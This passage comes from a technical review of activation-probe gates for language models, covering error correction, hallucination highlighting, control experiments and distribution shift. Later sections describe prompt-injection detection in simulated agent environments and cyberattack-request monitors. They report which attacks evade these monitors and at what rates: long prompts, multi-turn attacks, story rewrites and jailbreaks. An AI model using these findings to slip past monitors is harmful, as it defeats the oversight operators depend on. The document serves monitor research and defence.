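The problem might be the probe's target, since a planted error is not the same as a wrong final answer. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether the final answer was wrong, which is more useful. Their probe read the last token of a finished solution to a competition mathematics problem. On new problems, its AUROC was about 0.95 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.74 for the 7B version.

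They then asked the models to revise their solutions. The table shows the resulting accuracy, including the accuracy with a perfect trigger, which prompts a revision only when the answer is wrong.

| Policy | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never retry | 60% | 70% |
| Always retry | 57% | 67% |
| Retry only wrong answers | 61% | 71% |

When the 3B model always retried, it corrected about one wrong answer per 100 problems and changed about four right answers to wrong ones. A gate that chose when to retry could prevent nearly all of those new errors, but even a perfect gate would raise accuracy only about one percentage point above never retrying, because the model corrected just one in 40 of its wrong answers.

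*What Am I Missing?* (2026) similarly found that interrupting reasoning models with a question often changed the course of their reasoning but did not consistently move it towards the right answer. Interrupting at points of uncertainty also tended to make models doubt correct reasoning.

Retrying can work on simpler tasks. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on three-digit addition and used them to decide which steps of a word problem the model should redo. This improved accuracy while disrupting few correct steps.

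El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, extended the idea to models that read images. Four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters counted the objects in pictures that contained between one and nine. When a probe estimated the chance of a mistake at 50% or more, the system showed the model its first answer, told it that this was "definitely wrong" and asked for the correct count. They compared this method with rechecking every answer and with rechecking random answers at the same rate as the probe.

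| Policy | Smallest model, average gain | Other three models, average gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random gate | 1.4 points | 2.1 points |
| Always ask again | 2.3 points | 4.7 points |
| Probe gate | 7.2 points | 5.0 points |

These averages cover four sets of artificial images and one set of real photographs. The largest single gain was 15.6 points, for a 4-billion-parameter model, but always asking again gained 16.2 points in the same test. The probe clearly improved on always asking again only for the smallest model, which became less accurate on two of the five image sets when the system asked every time. For the other three models, the gate mainly helped by saving computation.

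The wording of the prompt also mattered. On three of the four artificial image sets, a message that admitted a mistake and began a step-by-step recount produced larger gains than one that said "definitely wrong", but it also made models more likely to abandon correct counts. With the "definitely wrong" message, models kept between 72% and 95% of the correct counts that the probe had wrongly flagged, depending on the image set.

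### Why a second look helps in some tasks

The results differ partly because the trials define success differently. Gemma got credit for withdrawing a false claim, while a model solving an arithmetic problem gets none for admitting that its answer is wrong. If Prasad and colleagues had counted only successful corrections, the original Gemma would have repaired about 0.5 claims per answer and harmed 0.7. The direct effect of the rechecks would then have been negative, as it was when Yuan and colleagues asked for a retry on every problem.

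A warning is also more informative in some tasks than in others. When the probe is right, telling a model that a picture does not contain six objects leaves eight possible answers, and the model can look at the image again. Ruling out one number in a mathematics problem leaves countless others, and the model has nothing new to consult. Prasad and colleagues' monitor at least identified the claim in question, whereas Goel and colleagues gave the same instruction to recheck every time.

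What the probe detects also matters. Prasad and colleagues' probe scored the same claim the model was about to reconsider, whereas Goel and colleagues' probe detected a problem earlier in the text that often did not decide the final answer. Yuan and colleagues' results show that predicting the final error is also not enough if the model cannot correct it.

Finally, most of the reduction in Gemma's hallucinations came from claims written after a correction. A long answer has room for dozens of such claims, but an arithmetic problem with two to four steps leaves room for almost none. With planted errors, one of Goel and colleagues' models wrote replies averaging only 18 tokens.

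### Warnings shown to people

If the model cannot repair an error, the system can warn the reader instead. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) present the most developed probe for this purpose in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. The probe scores every token as the model writes, so an interface could highlight an invented name, date or citation as soon as it appears. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues also compiled the questions that Prasad and colleagues used.

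To train the probe, Obeso and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity in a long answer and label it as supported or not. Every token took the label of its entity. This is crude because perhaps only the last digits are wrong in a phrase like "born in 2002". The researchers therefore gradually shifted training from scoring each token to scoring only the highest-rated token in each phrase. The probe then has to give a high score to only one token in a false phrase, but must still give low scores to all the tokens in a true one.

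On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe detected invented entities with an AUROC of 0.87, and adding LoRA adapters raised this to 0.90. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers disagree in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.71. At a false positive rate of 10%, the linear probe caught 65% of invented entities and the version with adapters caught 72%. The results were almost the same on medical questions, which the training data did not include. Because adapters alter the model, Obeso and colleagues recommend a training penalty that keeps its output close to the original model's.

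If an answer mentions 60 entities, 15 of them invented, the better probe would at those rates highlight about 11 of the invented entities, miss the other four, and wrongly highlight four or five real ones. It would also miss many errors that involve only real entities, such as crediting a real discovery to the wrong scientist.

Errors in the labels limit how precisely anyone can measure these rates. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labeling process found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may therefore be labeling mistakes.

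The length of the answers used for training also matters. On long answers, probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. On short answers, probes trained on long answers trailed those trained on short ones by less than 0.05. A designer who wants to flag errors in long answers therefore probably needs labeled long answers for training.

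Obeso and colleagues also tested a stricter response, stopping the answer and replacing it with "I don't know" as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80% of questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the threshold made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers, which Obeso and colleagues consider impractical for ordinary use. A mistaken highlight does less harm because the reader still gets the answer.

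No published trial appears to have measured what people do with warnings from an activation probe. The closest evidence on whether highlighting helps comes from highlights based on the model's output probabilities.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions each, with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no measure of uncertainty, another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red.

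People who saw shaded words agreed with the model 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who saw no uncertainty information. The diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers and made them check less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group without uncertainty information. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy (it was 64.8% with shaded words and 65.7% without uncertainty information), although a small effect could have gone undetected with 48 people per group.

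A possible explanation is that readers treat unmarked text as verified. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a probe that scores uncertainty for each part of an answer, warns of this risk. The risk is greatest when a model repeats the same false claim in every sample, because uncertainty scores based on consistency are then lowest.

Other user studies leave the question open. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) also based its highlights on token probabilities, and its participants could not consult outside sources. *HILL* (2024) tested an interface that flags likely hallucinations. In a survey, 17 people rated it better than ChatGPT's interface at drawing attention to hallucinations. The study also included five interviews about reliance.

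Obeso and colleagues' probe identifies invented entities in long answers much better than token probabilities do, so its highlights could be more useful than those people have seen so far. They could also make readers trust the unmarked text more. A trial would have to record both how often people check marked claims and how often they accept false claims that are unmarked.

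## Control experiments that isolate what the gate contributes

A gate can make an intervention look less harmful just by using it less often, and a random gate would do the same. To show that the probe's information helps, an experiment has to compare the probe's gate with one that intervenes equally often without that information.

### The random gate

A random gate fires as often as the probe's gate, but at randomly chosen moments. In the notation of the value formula, the probe's gate fires on a share r = πt + (1−π)f of all cases. For a random gate with the same firing rate, recall and the false positive rate both equal r. Subtracting its value from that of the probe's gate leaves

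π(1−π)(t − f)(B + C)

minus the cost of running the probe. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, the gate had a net gain of 305 units. Refusing the same number of requests at random would lose about 61, so the probe's information is worth about 366 units. The factor π(1−π) is small for rare conditions, so a probe for a rare condition adds little over chance unless B or C is large.

When a gate decides once per question, the random gate doesn't need to be run, because its expected accuracy is the average of the accuracies for always and never intervening, weighted by how often the gate fires. For example, the retrieval gate TARG fired on 34% of TriviaQA questions and scored 62.2%. Never retrieving scored 60.8% and always retrieving scored 57.6%, so a random gate would score about 59.7%. TARG's choice of questions therefore added about 2.5 points.

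This shortcut fails when a gate acts many times within one answer, because the interventions affect one another. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered each token of an answer with a fixed probability. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering a random half of the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity that came from steering all of them. On Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition rose with the share of steered tokens. A probe gate that steered half the tokens could therefore keep 95% of the effect and produce more fluent text than full steering, even if it chose tokens no better than chance.

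The gates in *Right Token, Right Time* pass this harder test. Eshraghi and colleagues set every gate's firing rate with steering switched on, because each intervention changes the activations that the gate reads next. On new prompts, all the gates stayed within four percentage points of the intended rate. When only a small share of tokens was steered, the two gates that measured alignment with the target behavior changed behavior two to three times as much as the random gate did. This advantage shrank as the share grew. With half the tokens steered on Gemma 2 2B, a random gate lowered the toxicity score by 0.12, a gate that responded to the current activation lowered it by 0.21, and one that also tracked recent tokens lowered it by 0.24.

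A probe's measured gain can also shrink when the comparison is a random control. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) describes a probe that guides the choice between candidate next tokens while a model reasons. With a budget of 64 interventions, accuracy was 4.3 points higher than with standard sampling, but only 2.7 points higher than with random choices. The 95% interval for the 2.7-point gain included zero.

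Another useful control is to intervene on a fixed schedule. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared scheduled reminders with reminders triggered when a model drifted from its assigned persona. With the same wording, the triggered reminders did not keep the persona more stable overall, even though they came at least as often as the scheduled ones.

### Withholding steering before useful checks

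Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and often pause to check a result, typically with a word such as "Wait". *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) makes Qwen3 1.7B continue the solution instead by adding a steering vector at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this shortened the output by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. On competition problems, it shortened the output by only 14.1% and lowered accuracy by 7.0 points. Steering may be removing checks that would have caught an error, although Vitenko's tests don't rule out other causes.

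If so, a gate could help by withholding steering when a useful check is about to start. To find such checks, Vitenko took 1,000 unsteered solutions and made the model give its current answer before and after each of 43,539 checks. Only 1.8% of the checks changed a wrong answer to a right one, while 41.4% left a right answer unchanged, 55.6% left the answer wrong, and 1.2% replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A logistic-regression probe that read the activation at each paragraph break predicted with an AUROC of 0.84 whether a useful check would start next.

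Vitenko set the threshold so the gate would fire at 10% of paragraph breaks in unsteered text. Each time it fired, the system withheld steering at that break and the next three. The control also withheld steering for blocks of four breaks, but started the blocks at random. The table compares the two on 400 hard problems from the MATH dataset, with four answers to each. The counts of checks come from a sample of 200 solutions per method.

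| | Probe gate | Random skipping |
|---|---:|---:|
| Breaks left unsteered | 27.8% | 28.2% |
| Accuracy | 86.75% | 87.75% |
| Tokens saved | 20.1% | 29.5% |
| Useful checks per solution | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Redundant checks per solution | 7.6 | 2.9 |

The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −2.7 to +0.6 points. The difference in tokens is too large to be due to chance. The probe gate therefore saved fewer tokens without measurably improving accuracy.

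The main reason is that only about 0.5% of paragraph breaks came just before a useful check. On unsteered text, the gate caught 37% of these, nearly four times as many as random firing would, but it fired at 10% of all breaks, which implies that only about 2% of its firings came just before a useful check. Most firings therefore left the model free to carry out checks that changed nothing. The gate preserved about 16 redundant checks for every useful one, compared with 12 for random skipping.

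The AUROC of 0.84 may also reflect the easier task of predicting whether any check comes next, rather than whether a useful one does. Of all breaks, 29% came before a check. On these data, a detector that identified every upcoming check but could not tell useful ones from redundant ones would have an AUROC of about 0.86. If it fired at 10% of breaks, it would catch about 35% of the useful checks. Vitenko's probe did about as well on both measures. A separate probe that only had to distinguish useful from redundant checks had an AUROC of 0.75, so the activations do contain some information about usefulness. A better control for this gate would skip steering before randomly chosen checks rather than at randomly chosen breaks.

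Keeping twice as many useful checks did not raise accuracy either. A check that corrects the current answer may not change the final one, because the model might have found the mistake later anyway. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* found a similar mismatch between planted errors and wrong final answers.

Vitenko tested only one probe and one skipping rule, so a stricter threshold or shorter skips might work better. Changing the vector instead of the timing did not help. A vector built only from redundant checks pointed almost the same way as one built from useful checks, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99. It reduced accuracy about as much as the original vector did.

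### Gates that read no activations

A probe gate that beats a random gate is still unnecessary if a simpler signal works as well. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested this by steering three models towards "I don't know" on 4,000 factual questions, with the aim of withholding wrong answers without losing right ones. Steering worked best on uncertain errors, where the model repeated its wrong answer in at most two of five further attempts and never gave the right one.

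The probe read the last token of the prompt, and its gate fired if the score was above the 90th percentile of the probe's scores on correctly answered questions. An entropy gate applied the same rule to the spread of the model's probabilities for the first answer token. Another control steered the model on every question, but weakly enough to lose only as many right answers as the probe gate did. In the table, "lost" is the share of right answers that became abstentions, and "withheld" is the increase in abstentions on uncertain errors, both in percentage points.

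| Policy | Llama 3.1 8B, lost | Llama 3.1 8B, withheld | Qwen3.5 9B, lost | Qwen3.5 9B, withheld | Gemma 3 12B, lost | Gemma 3 12B, withheld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Steer every question | 7.5 | 44.4 | 3.0 | 30.1 | 0.8 | 18.3 |
| Steer every question, weaker | 2.5 | 24.9 | 0.8 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 15.0 |
| Probe gate | 2.5 | 28.9 | 0.8 | 25.2 | 0.6 | 17.4 |
| Entropy gate | 3.4 | 40.0 | 1.3 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 18.0 |

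The probe gate withheld more errors than weaker steering on all three models, by a large margin on Qwen and a small one on Llama and Gemma, so its benefit did not come only from steering less. But the entropy gate did about as well as the probe gate. On Llama, the entropy gate withheld 11 percentage points more of the uncertain errors than the probe gate and lost eight more right answers out of 845. The probe gate was better on both measures on Qwen, and the two were nearly tied on Gemma. Choosing which questions to steer was therefore worthwhile in this experiment, but reading activations to choose them had no consistent advantage over using entropy.

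In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared how well probes and output confidence detected wrong answers to 500 trivia questions. They calculated confidence from the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, adjusted for its length. For the probe, they report the best AUROC across the last prompt token and the first four answer tokens.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | AUROC, probe | AUROC, confidence |
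|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia 160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia 410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence did better on five of the seven models. In their text, Roy and colleagues mention six models and put the largest gaps at 0.157 for Pythia 6.9B and 0.087 for Qwen, but the itemized results above give 0.101 and 0.081.

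These models are old and small. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Qwen is the only one of the seven trained to follow instructions. The probes were also weaker than most described so far, perhaps partly because they had few examples to learn from. For example, GPT-2 Small answered only 66 of the 500 questions correctly. On long answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, Obeso and colleagues found that probes detected invented entities much better than output-based measures. The comparison in *Detection Without Correction* is therefore good evidence that probe studies need a confidence baseline, but weak evidence about which signal would work better on a current model.

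### Why detection may not lead to correction

Roy and colleagues also tried to correct the wrong answers by steering. For each model, they took the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers and added it at one layer, only at the last prompt token. They tried six strengths, three in each direction. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers.

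They offer two explanations, but their experiment does not show which is more likely. The direction may be correlated with wrong answers without helping to cause them. Or it may help cause them, but a fixed push at one layer and one token may be the wrong way to use it.

Other studies support the point that a direction can be good for detection but poor for steering. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the best direction for detecting truthfulness had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the mean difference when both disrupted neutral text equally. This difference cannot explain the failure here, because Roy and colleagues already used a mean difference. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction, including the probe's weights and a mean difference, and none consistently improved answers to new questions. One, a small add-on trained to earn a reward for success,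 raised the reward in training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks.

A rate of exactly zero suggests that the intervention may also have been at fault, because almost any disturbance should correct a few errors where the right and wrong answers were nearly tied. In the abstention experiment, even a random direction corrected 6% to 9% of the errors for which the model sometimes produced the right answer. Roy and colleagues don't report how often their steering changed an answer at all, so it may have been too weak to matter or strong enough to ruin the text. Many of the errors were probably also impossible to correct by steering, since no direction can supply a fact that a model never learned. MERA, which steers when predicted error is high, did improve accuracy on some tasks with a fixed set of answers.

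A gate can trigger retrieval or abstention, so the failure to correct answers is not a failure of gating. Roy and colleagues think the probe's remaining advantage is that it gives a signal before the model writes its first token, whereas their confidence measure requires a complete answer. Between the last prompt token and four tokens into the answer, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.663 to 0.580 on Pythia 1.4B (p = 0.012) and from 0.630 to 0.601 on Qwen (p = 0.038). Roy and colleagues write that the Pythia difference remains significant after a correction for testing seven models, but that correction requires a p-value below about 0.007, so neither difference passes.

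This advantage is limited because an entropy gate can also fire before any text appears. The model computes its probabilities for the first token in the same pass as the activation at the last prompt token. The abstention experiment compared the probe with entropy at that point. With abstentions included, the probe was better than entropy on all three models at predicting whether any of six attempts would produce the right answer, but it was no better at separating uncertain errors from confident ones.

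### Matched negatives

Comparing a probe with a random gate does not show what the probe has learned. If the true cases in a dataset are longer than the negatives, the probe can beat the random gate by measuring length. Matched negatives remove such shortcuts because they resemble the true cases in everything except the condition of interest.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) applied this control to six open models acting as agents in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with applications for banking, office work, Slack and travel booking. Researchers usually train an injection probe on runs that contain an attack. The positive examples are the moments just after the agent has read the injected text, and the negative examples are other moments in the same runs. The two groups therefore also differ in their position in the conversation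 and in how much text the agent has just read.

To find out how much these differences reveal, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier without the text or activations, using only seven numbers, including the step number and the length of the latest tool output. In applications that appeared in training, its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, close to the standard probes' 0.99 to 1.00.

They then built two kinds of matched negatives. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A look-alike keeps the attack's formatting, including a message addressed to the agent and signed with the user's name, but replaces the malicious request with harmless news, such as a new meeting time. Against clean twins, the seven-number classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75.

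Adding matched negatives to the training data removed most of the false alarms. The table shows the median share of cases flagged at a threshold of 0.5. All four columns use the same type of classifier, so the differences between them come from the training data. For the new applications, Kale and Vishwanath trained on two of the four applications and tested on the other two.

| Case | Familiar applications, standard data | Familiar applications, matched negatives | New applications, standard data | New applications, matched negatives |
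|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean twins | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to people | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Attacks without special formatting | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

Each kind of negative example mostly fixed only the shortcut it targeted. Adding only clean twins cut false alarms on twins to 22% but left them at 89% on look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes to 12% but left them at 37% on twins. The training look-alikes used only one attack format. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other formats, the improved probe still flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, down from 92%.

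False alarms also fell in new applications, but detection was less reliable. The probe's scores were lower overall, so many attacks without special formatting no longer reached 0.5. The result also depended on how Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold. When they set it to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, matched negatives raised the share of successful attacks caught in new applications from 69% to 82%. When they set the same 1% rate on the new application's own traffic, the share fell from 82% to 74%. A threshold that strict is already above the scores of most clean twins, so removing the shortcut helps less.

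They also trained a simple text classifier on word counts from the latest tool output, using the same matched negatives. With the threshold from the training applications, it caught a median of 100% of successful attacks in familiar applications, compared with 95% for the probe. In new applications, it caught 38%, compared with 82% for the probe. Reading activations therefore helped mainly because the threshold transferred better to new applications, which a test on familiar applications alone would not have shown.

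### What a convincing experiment includes

A convincing experiment fixes the probe and threshold before testing, then compares the gate with never intervening and always intervening. If the intervention's strength is adjustable, the experiment should also include a weaker ungated version that does as much harm as the gated one. The tests of DSAS came close to this by setting the same limits on side effects for every method and letting each steer as strongly as those limits allowed. Comparing CAST with the same vector at full strength doesn't show how much of its benefit a weaker ungated vector would provide.

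The random gate should fire as often as the probe's gate does during the intervention, and its firings should cluster in the same way. Vitenko's control skipped blocks of four breaks for this reason. If the condition can occur only at certain moments, a second random gate should fire at a random selection of those moments. Comparing the probe's gate with a random one reveals little if the probe fires almost everywhere, as it did on the planted errors in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. The test set therefore also needs plenty of cases in which the condition is absent.

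Other comparisons test whether the gate needs to use the model's activations. Researchers should run the same intervention with a gate based on output probabilities, then with one based on the text or simple facts about it, tuning each threshold as carefully as the probe's. For steering, they should also try a random vector of the same length to test whether the direction matters.

The test data should include both matched negatives and ordinary traffic. Matched negatives can reveal whether the probe relies on a shortcut, but they are too unusual to show how often the gate would fire in practice. Precision should be measured on traffic with a realistic base rate, or adjusted to reflect one.

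The experiment should measure the outcome that the gate is supposed to improve and any downsides of using it, with enough data to detect a plausible gain. With 1,600 answers per method, Vitenko's 95% interval for the difference in accuracy extended about 1.7 points on either side of the estimate. Halving that margin would take about four times as many questions.

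## Tests on inputs the probe was not trained for

A gate can pass all of these controls and still fail later because its inputs or the system around the probe change. Users paste in whole codebases, spread a request over many turns, raise topics missing from the training data or connect the model to new applications. An operator may also run the model at a different numerical precision, or the developer may replace it with an updated version.

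Such changes can make the probe worse at ranking positive cases above negative ones. They can also move all the scores up or down together, which leaves the ranking intact but puts the threshold in the wrong place.

### How a good ranking can hide a bad threshold

Suppose the raw scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of dangerous requests follow the same curve centered on 4. The gate fires when a score is above 2.33. The table shows what happens if a change in the inputs or the model raises or lowers every score by 1.

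| Change to every score | AUROC | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.998 | 1.0% | 95% |
| Plus 1 | 0.998 | 9.2% | 99.6% |
| Minus 1 | 0.998 | 0.04% | 75% |

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change AUROC, because the scores stay in the same order. But if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, adding 1 to every score reduces the gate's precision from about 9% to about 1%. Subtracting 1 may be worse, because the gate misses five times as many dangerous requests, and the problem is harder to notice when nobody complains about false alarms.

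A fixed threshold can fire more or less often on new kinds of text than on the text used to set it. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a probe's threshold to fire at 10% of positions in the Pile, a large collection of text. The same threshold fired at 3.8% of positions in number-heavy answers and 12.7% in chat instructions. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers for malicious prompts on datasets left out of training and found that the best overall threshold was 0.01 instead of the default 0.5. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on curated harmless prompts may have a very different false positive rate on real chatbot traffic.

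### Short attacks in long prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most detailed study of such shifts. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their 3,175 training examples were short prompts, apart from 41 multi-turn attacks. The test data included prompts that filled most of Gemini's million-token limit with code. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last code repository.

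Averaging the probe's scores over all tokens fails badly on long prompts. Suppose ordinary tokens have a raw score of −1 and the 50 tokens of a harmful request have a score of 5. In a 100-token prompt, the average is 2. In a 900,000-token prompt, it is −0.9997, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request.

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight. It first passes each activation through a small neural network, which gives a vector y_j for token j, and then computes

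score = Σ exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ exp(q·y_j)

The learned vector q determines how much weight a token gets, and v determines its score. Kramár and colleagues use several such pairs, called heads, and add up their outputs. Their plain attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed 88% of the long attacks. This contradicts their statement that the weighting makes attention probes fire too often on long inputs.

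A likely reason is that the formula makes all tokens in a prompt share a total weight of 1, so each added token leaves less weight for a harmful one. If a harmful token's q·y is 8 higher than every other token's, it gets 75% of the weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 0.3% in a 900,000-token prompt.

Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe replaces the weighted average with a maximum:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

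Each head contributes the score of its highest-scoring token, so ordinary tokens elsewhere cannot dilute it. But a longer prompt has more tokens that could cause a false alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a spurious high score, a 500-token prompt would contain at least one such score 0.05% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. A threshold that works on short prompts can therefore be much too low for long ones. One MultiMax version with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

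The rolling-window probe is a compromise that applies the attention formula to each run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. A harmful token is weighed against only nine others, and an odd token is less likely to trigger the gate by itself.

### Error rates by type of input

The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Kramár and colleagues prompted to classify the same inputs. They set the probes' thresholds on separate validation data, which contained no long prompts. The first four rows show false positive rates and the next five show the share of attacks missed.

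| Input | Mean linear probe | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling window | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyday short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Harmless long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
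| Long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.3% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The rolling-window probe largely solved the length problem without long training examples. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked slightly better, missing 1.3% of long attacks at about the same false positive rate, but was 22 times as expensive. An automated search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the probe's code, also produced designs that use maximums.

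These designs help particularly with shifts in input length. On 12 public classification datasets without such a shift, plain attention probes did about as well as any alternative.

Attacks spread over several turns and attacks rewritten as stories remained unsolved problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the stories by working each harmful request into a narrative. To exclude requests that the rewriting had made harmless, Kramár and colleagues counted an attack only if Gemini's answer was at least as harmful as one from a version without safety training. The rolling-window probe missed 42% of these attacks and Flash missed 21%.

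Kramár and colleagues rank the classifiers by a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on everyday traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. In their itemized results, one rolling-window variant has an error rate of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although they write in the text that this variant beats all the language models. The probes come close at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but none beats Flash on this measure.

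### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues' two-threshold cascade uses the rolling-window probe and sends uncertain cases, whose scores fall between the thresholds, to Flash. To choose the thresholds, they start by sending every case to Flash. They then reassign cases to the probe from both ends of its score range, always choosing those that add the least error per Flash call avoided.

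The best combination of the probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than either alone. Sending Flash more cases than in this combination made the results worse, because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Flash as the second stage cost more and gave worse results.

Kramár and colleagues report that the cascade sends about 8% of cases to Flash, though an appendix gives about 3%. They estimate that the cascade costs roughly a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything, which fits the lower figure better unless those cases are unusually short. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for improved accuracy.

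A cascade can correct the probe only on cases whose scores fall between the thresholds. The mean linear probe gives long attacks nearly the same score as harmless code, so a cascade built on it would clear most of these attacks without sending them to Flash. The designer therefore needs to check how the probe scores new kinds of attack, as well as how accurate the second classifier is.

McKenzie and colleagues also combined their probe, which detects high-stakes conversations, with language models. They sent the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median to a language model and averaged the two scores. Sending 40% of cases to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B worked as well as using that model for every case. Adding a 1-billion-parameter model also improved the results, even though that model alone did worse than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

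Looking for uncertain cases around the median made sense because half of the test conversations were high-stakes. In traffic where only one conversation in 100 is high-stakes, the median conversation would be an ordinary harmless one. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using this rule in deployment.

### New topics and a few examples from the target

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe entirely on synthetic data, about 8,000 short texts that GPT-4o wrote on subjects from medicine to household chores, in varying tones, lengths and languages. They removed texts that a simple word-count classifier could label too easily, so that the probe couldn't rely on words such as "trivial". They then tested the probe on six outside datasets, including medical records, mental health posts, tool-use conversations and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

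The average AUROC of about 0.91 shows that much of what the probe learned carries over to real text. A classifier trained on word statistics from the same synthetic data did far worse. Kale and Vishwanath also found that activations transferred to new applications better than word counts did.

On the mental health posts, however, nearly all the language-model classifiers beat the probes, and McKenzie and colleagues don't know why. The relation between the probe's score and the true share of high-stakes cases also differed between datasets. The scores were usually too low, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss more high-stakes cases than it would if the scores were accurate probabilities.

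Mixing topics within a prompt also caused errors. The probe's score was lower for a prompt that asked for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people than for the harmful request alone. Harmless text can therefore dilute the score even in a two-sentence prompt.

In an online summary of the study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that 32 labeled examples from the target data raised the probe's average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than any of the language models they had prompted. This comparison favors the probe somewhat, because the language models received no examples from the target data. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples.

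Half of the added examples were high-stakes, a balance that is easy to get from a labeled dataset but harder to get from live traffic. If one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, a reviewer would have to read about 16,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 16 of them. Reviewing the highest-scoring conversations is faster but would leave out the kinds of cases the probe misses.

### Adding an instruction before reading the activations

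Another approach is to change the text that the model processes just before the probe reads its activations. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message and read the activation at its last token. The software then restored the model's stored state from before the instruction, so the instruction did not affect the answer to the user. The full instruction was 29 tokens, so it added little computation.

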